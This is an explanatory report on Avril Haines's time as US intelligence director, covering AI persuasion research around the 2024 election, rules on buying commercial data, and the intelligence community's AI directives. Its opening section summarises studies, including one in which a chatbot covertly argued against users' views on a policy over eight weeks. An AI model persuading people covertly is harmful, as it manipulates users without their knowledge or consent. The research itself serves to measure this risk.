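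Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to it. AEI, a US think tank, summarised one experiment on the 2024 race in which a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

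*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI changed their ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

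Most of this advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This supports Haines's emphasis on scale and efficiency, although she was describing propaganda, not conversation.

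A foreign government, however, will find few voters willing to debate its chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing covert influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

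This suggests that getting people's attention is harder than finding the right argument. The test also favored the persuader, since Russia did not control a chatbot that Americans used every day. But the hidden argument appeared only when the policy came up, so some participants may have seen it rarely. Neither study tested the methods Russia used in 2024. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The Walz video was manipulation. Russia also wanted to provoke violence and weaken trust in the result, and neither effect can be measured by a shift of opinion on one policy.

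ODNI's September judgment looks sound on this evidence. AI made foreign propaganda quicker and cheaper to produce in 2024, but there is no good evidence that it changed the election result.

### Why some people ignore a warning

A warning also has to persuade people, and Haines had seen one fail in some regions. At CSIS in April 2024, she described the American effort to reveal that Russia was preparing a false pretext for war before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She said the effort had worked well with the public in Europe, but not in Africa or, for the most part, in South America.

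Officials brought in experts to study the polling. They found that many people in Africa and South America had already accepted Russia's claim that NATO was the aggressor. A warning that Moscow was inventing an excuse to attack made little sense to people who believed Russia was defending itself. Haines concluded that people more readily believe things that fit what they already believe. Europeans were also much closer to the danger, so prior belief may not be the whole explanation.

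If she was right, a fast and accurate notice could still fail with the voters most inclined to believe a fake. Rubio had raised the same difficulty in May, when he predicted that a candidate's opponents would treat any official correction as government meddling. The lesson also helps explain why a fake needs so little polish, since people who already thought badly of Walz did not need a flawless deepfake to be convinced.

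### What became of the center

Tulsi Gabbard, Haines's successor, scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2025 and moved its work into other parts of ODNI, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. Republicans supported the change, arguing that the center's efforts against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservatives' speech. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Gabbard chose two officials to jointly coordinate the agencies' work on election threats. They told congressional aides that ODNI would keep the existing notification framework.

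The procedure remained in place, but with less support. CISA lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff, and cut back its election training and its digital security help for state and local officials. Haines had expected some of those officials to be the first to tell voters about a fake. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how a warning from the intelligence agencies would now reach them.

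## How intelligence agencies should use AI and the data it needs

Intelligence agencies need data to use AI, and some of the most useful data is for sale. Commercially available information is data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy, such as phone location records from data brokers. Haines's office spent more than two years writing rules for buying it. She issued her directive on AI last, three days before she left office.

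### Location records without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of someone's movements. But brokers openly sell the same kind of information about millions of Americans, and intelligence agencies can buy it without a warrant. According to Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, agencies interpret *Carpenter* as applying only when the government compels a company to disclose past cell tower records, not when a company sells data willingly.

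Brokers may remove the names, but a buyer can often restore them by combining datasets. For example, a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday probably belongs to the person who lives at the first and works at the second.

Haines's office, ODNI, wrote in its *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) that people often regard records sold commercially as harmless on their own, but large amounts of them, combined with better analytic tools, can threaten privacy. It added that adversaries can buy the same data and analyze it with AI. Banning US agencies from buying the data would therefore not hide Americans' movements from foreign spies.

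Some commercial data raises much less of a privacy problem. ODNI's best example of the value of commercial data was satellite imagery, which helped Washington convince its allies that Russia planned to invade Ukraine. That is a good argument for buying such imagery, but it doesn't show that agencies need to buy Americans' location histories.

### What her advisers found

Haines asked a panel of outside advisers how the agencies should handle such data. In its January 2022 report, which ODNI (2022) later released in part, the panel found that the agencies' rules treated data for sale as public and so regulated it less strictly than other information. The panel thought this no longer made sense, because brokers now sold details about nearly everyone that a government could once have obtained only by investigating a particular person, if at all.

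The agencies also did not know what data they had bought. Earlier attempts to find out from purchasing records had failed, so the panel's first recommendation was to catalogue the data each agency acquired and how the agency used it. The panel also recommended common standards for buying and using the data, and more precise guidance on protecting sensitive data. Its report argues about good policy but does not settle whether the purchases were lawful, because the panel did not do its own legal analysis.

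CBS News (2023) quoted the panel's warning that even properly controlled data could increase the government's power to look into private lives to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions".

ODNI published the report in June 2023. In ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023), Haines said she had "readily agreed" when Senator Ron Wyden asked her to release whatever was unclassified. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, credited the release to Wyden and to a freedom-of-information request from his own organisation, the privacy group EPIC. Both accounts may be right. Haines did not resist publication, but nearly seventeen months passed before the public saw the report she had commissioned.

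### The rules of May 2024

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) gave the agencies until August 2024 to adopt common rules. Every purchase must serve a genuine mission or administrative need. Agencies may not use the data to disadvantage people because of traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, or to act against someone solely for exercising a constitutional right.

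Stricter rules apply to "sensitive" data. Bought data counts as sensitive if an agency expects it to contain a substantial volume of information that identifies Americans. A much smaller volume is enough if the data covers matters such as health, finances or political opinions, or activities that over time "establish a pattern of life". Before acquiring such data, an agency must:

1. confirm that the data would support an authorised task and that the agency has legal authority to acquire it;
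2. assess the risks to privacy, and whether filtering or masking Americans' details would still leave the data useful;
3. make a reasonable effort to find out where the data came from, and assess its quality and the security risks of buying it;
4. decide whether its value probably outweighs the risks that remain;
5. get approval from the head of the agency or a senior delegate, who must document the decision.

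In an emergency, the agency can buy first and complete these steps promptly afterwards. ODNI reissued the framework in late 2024 as a formal policy memorandum with almost identical rules.

Location records would probably count as sensitive, because they show a pattern of life. An agency would have to justify the purchase, limit how much data it took and protect what it kept. But if its own officials judged the records valuable enough, it could still buy them without a warrant.

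### The critics, and her reply

This was the main objection in Just Security's assessment. Where the law requires a warrant, Congress or the courts have already weighed privacy against the government's needs, and the framework lets agencies weigh them again themselves. The assessment favoured legislation instead, such as the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed 219 to 199 in April 2024. The bill would stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying location data and certain other records about Americans.

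ODNI could argue that it makes little sense to bar the government from buying data that any company can buy. Just Security argued that ODNI had already conceded that the government is different by writing special rules for it. That argument is persuasive because the government, unlike a marketing firm, can use a person's location history to put them in prison.

The assessment also found that the framework's details leave agencies too much discretion. The framework does not name location data, biometrics or browsing history as sensitive, and does not define a "substantial volume". Agencies can leave privacy officials and lawyers out of a purchase for operational security reasons. The assessment slightly overstates the leeway in emergencies. It says agencies can waive the required steps, but the framework only lets agencies postpone them.

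At the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2024, Haines accepted that not everybody was happy with the framework, but said that publishing it let critics point to a rule and explain why they disagreed. She had argued in February, in Just Security's *A Conversation with Avril Haines* (2024), that the executive branch has to interpret the law for itself because much national security work never comes before a judge. She said that publishing the resulting rules is one way to let outsiders check them, though she admitted that it takes a very long time.

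Haines was right that publishing the rules makes it possible to argue about them, and Just Security's critique depended on their publication. But that doesn't justify the rules themselves, and outsiders still cannot see what the agencies buy. The reporting requirements may matter more here, since each agency must report its sensitive data to ODNI every year and ODNI must publish an account every two years.

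At the same February event, Haines said that agencies sometimes warn they will lose useful intelligence because of a privacy limit, and that political leaders may reasonably accept that loss. The same reasoning could apply to requiring a warrant to buy location data, though she did not make that argument.

### Open sources first

Bought data is also a main source of open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly or commercially available information to answer a specific need. In early 2024, Haines and the CIA director, William Burns, signed a strategy for open-source intelligence, ODNI's *The INT of First Resort* (2024). "INT" is the agencies' shorthand for a type of intelligence. Federal News Network read the title as a tacit admission that spy agencies have traditionally preferred secret sources to public ones.

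AI was to help analysts work through this material, but the strategy also treated AI as a danger. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agencies wanted new methods and training to deal with generative AI, including the false information it can produce. The two aims conflict because an analyst who turns to public material first relies on the kind of source that an adversary can fake most easily.

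On 2 December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI. Federal News Network reported that the standard gave analysts explicit instructions. Good citations matter more when analysts use AI, because two reports that rely on the same AI summary may be mistaken for independent confirmation.

### What AI was to do for analysts

Haines's general plan for the agencies, ODNI's *2023 National Intelligence Strategy* (2023), had six goals. Breaking Defense's *From information war to emerging tech, new IC strategy centers competition* (2023) reported that one was to strengthen the agencies' expertise in languages, technology and foreign cultures, partly by using AI, "big data" and open sources. Another included automation in how the agencies buy technology.

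On 22 November 2024, Haines opened an institute for research on national security data at the University of Virginia. In *DNI Haines Remarks at National Security Data and Policy Institute Inauguration Ceremony*, Haines (2024) said that insight for policymakers "starts with data" and that intelligence agencies had to be able to use what they collected quickly, lawfully and in keeping with American values. She hoped the institute would help agencies prepare staff for "the most productive human-machine partnerships". She also praised the university for teaching technology to liberal arts students, because the country was short of people with AI skills.

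Haines did not describe what such a partnership would look like or say which parts of an analyst's job a machine should take over. Her sentence about technology pushing the agencies "even further and faster" over the next decade closely follows one from her introduction to an earlier data strategy, quoted in MeriTalk's *New Intel Data Strategy Echoes AI First Approach*. In the earlier version, she singled out the internet and AI. The speech is therefore better evidence of a settled official position than of new thinking about AI.

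### Why the agencies needed private firms

Private companies build the most capable AI systems. Haines, who had consulted for Palantir and worked at WestExec before becoming DNI, told an industry conference on 27 August 2024 that companies now had knowledge and skills that the government needed and could not find among its own staff (*DNI Haines' As-Delivered Remarks at 2024 INSA/AFCEA Intelligence and National Security Summit*, 2024). She recalled that when she was a physics student, the federal government paid for almost all the leading research. Over the past 30 years, she said, business spending on research had accelerated while federal spending had largely levelled off.

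She gave two further reasons. Companies' decisions increasingly affect national security, intentionally or not, and technology firms are often the first to encounter threats to elections or computer networks. Foreign spies also want what the companies know, so protecting the companies has become part of the agencies' work.

Haines's remedies included rewarding agency staff in performance reviews for working with companies and universities, and having specially trained staff prepare less classified versions of intelligence that companies could read. A new Office of Partnership Engagement in ODNI would manage the effort and measure its success. For analysts, she announced an outside research council and a larger exchange programme with private-sector experts.

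Other measures dealt with buying technology. A company needs a secure room to do classified work, so ODNI was preparing guidance to help agencies sponsor such rooms for contractors. It would also study whether FBI and Homeland Security facilities in technology centres could be shared. Purchasing staff would take courses on how new technology companies operate, and the agencies would use more flexible contracts. A pilot team would inform companies in priority industries about threats from foreign spies.

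Most of this was still a plan, with few dates and no budget. Haines said that the agencies had "often tried, and failed" to do this well, and that the first attempts would be bumpy. She also asked companies to help work out how to govern disruptive technologies. That makes sense because they understand the technology best, but it also gives them a say in rules for products they want to sell, a conflict of interest she did not discuss.

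### The National Security Memorandum on AI

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a directive on how national security agencies should use, protect and govern AI. It is usually called the National Security Memorandum on AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, introduced it in a speech at the National Defense University.

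The memorandum made foreign threats to American AI companies a top-tier intelligence priority, which Sullivan said would bring more people and money to the problem. It also directed agencies to give AI developers timely warnings about hacking and espionage, and to propose easier ways of working with AI and cloud companies that did not usually sell to the government. Sullivan wanted the agencies to start using the most advanced systems soon after companies developed them, because having the best models would not help if a rival deployed its own faster.

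A companion framework set limits on use and minimum practices for managing risk. Sullivan said that under it agencies would avoid uses contrary to the country's values, guard against harmful bias and keep effective human oversight. He argued that such rules would speed adoption, because officials are slow to use systems they do not trust. He compared the rules to the safety standards that let early railways run faster trains. The argument is plausible, but his only evidence was the railway comparison.

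ODNI also issued interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind tools such as ChatGPT. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models* (2024) lists the guidance's main requirements: lawful acquisition, protection for information about Americans and regular reviews of privacy effects.

### Who answers for the analysis

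In May 2024 the agencies still had no common rules for AI. They had worked under ethical principles from 2020 and set their own limits, The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 17 January 2025 Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applied Biden's memorandum and its companion framework to all 18 organisations.

Under the directive, staff "shall remain responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's findings. Anyone who receives data must be told, for example by a watermark, if AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless secrecy prevents this.

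The directive also created jobs and deadlines:

| Task | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | The head of each organisation | 30 days after signature |
| Report any waiver of a minimum risk practice | The organisation granting it | 3 days |
| Warn of planned changes to an AI system that could seriously disrupt another organisation | The organisation making the change | At least 30 days ahead |
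| Report to the DNI on oversight of AI | ODNI's civil liberties officer | At least once a year |
| Set up a central register of AI models | The community's chief AI officer | None |
| Issue guidance on using AI with data about Americans | The community's chief AI officer | None |

It prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias in the agencies' AI and bars them from training AI on data that an agency obtained or used unlawfully. It also addresses a problem particular to spy agencies, that a model may reproduce secrets it was given. If a model was given a top-secret report and could reproduce it, all of the model's output is top secret by default, even a news summary, though staff can assign a lower classification where the rules support it. This protects secrets but makes the output harder to share.

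Analysts can't catch every mistake, even if they are held responsible. Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to pick the 20 most important messages out of 10,000. She can read those 20 carefully, but she won't know what the system missed unless she searches the rest. The directive's audits and continuing tests should help because they can measure how often a system misses things, which no single analyst can do.

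The waivers are a weaker point, because an agency can excuse itself from a minimum practice as long as it reports the decision. ODNI's civil liberties officer can see the waiver, but the directive gives that officer no power to overturn it. Just Security had criticised much the same discretion in the rules on commercial data.

Haines also left a difficult privacy question open. Her office had described the combination of bought data and powerful analytic tools as a threat to privacy, but she left office before there were rules specifically for that combination. The directive requires agencies to follow the commercial data rules when they train AI. It leaves further guidance on models trained with bought data, and on using AI to analyse information about Americans, to the chief AI officer, with no deadline for either.

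### What survives under Clayton and Ratcliffe

Most of these policies were still formally in place in 2026. In July, ODNI listed the commercial data memorandum among its policies, and the agencies' page of AI documents, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still included the companion framework and the interim guidance on foundation models. In April, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed the AI directive and a directive on working with "non-state entities", which, judging by its title, partly overlaps with her private-sector initiative. The open-source strategy runs only to the end of 2026.

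The Trump administration amended the AI directive, citing the president's orders of 20 January 2025 against diversity programmes. The original text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the intelligence community's diversity chief a role in work on bias and discrimination, which the amendment removed. The amendment kept the ban on unlawful bias and the rule that staff answer for their analysis.

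In March 2026 ODNI's *Policies* carried a notice that the intelligence community's policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction", so a policy on the list may still have little effect. But Congress requires the DNI to maintain AI policies for the agencies, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, so a successor who rewrites Haines's rules must still keep some in place.

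Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became DNI in 2026. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee before his confirmation, he promised a thorough review of ODNI's functions and staffing. In October he also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Holding both jobs is a sharper break with Haines than any change to the directive, because she tried to keep intelligence separate from policy. Clayton now oversees the agencies that assess foreign AI and also leads domestic AI policy, so he will find it harder to show that his intelligence work is independent of his policy work.

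CIA Director John Ratcliffe has put more weight on speed than Haines did. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," he said, adding that no approach is free of risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). He differs from Haines partly in tone, since her directive also aimed to "accelerate and increase" the use of AI, and in August 2024 she had called for a culture of "responsible risk acceptance". The practical test is how often agencies now waive the minimum safeguards, but the public cannot see that.

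Few comments by Haines on AI have emerged since she left office. The Carnegie Council's notice of her October 2025 lecture, *The Ethics of Decision-Making in National Security* (Haines, 2025), does not mention AI.
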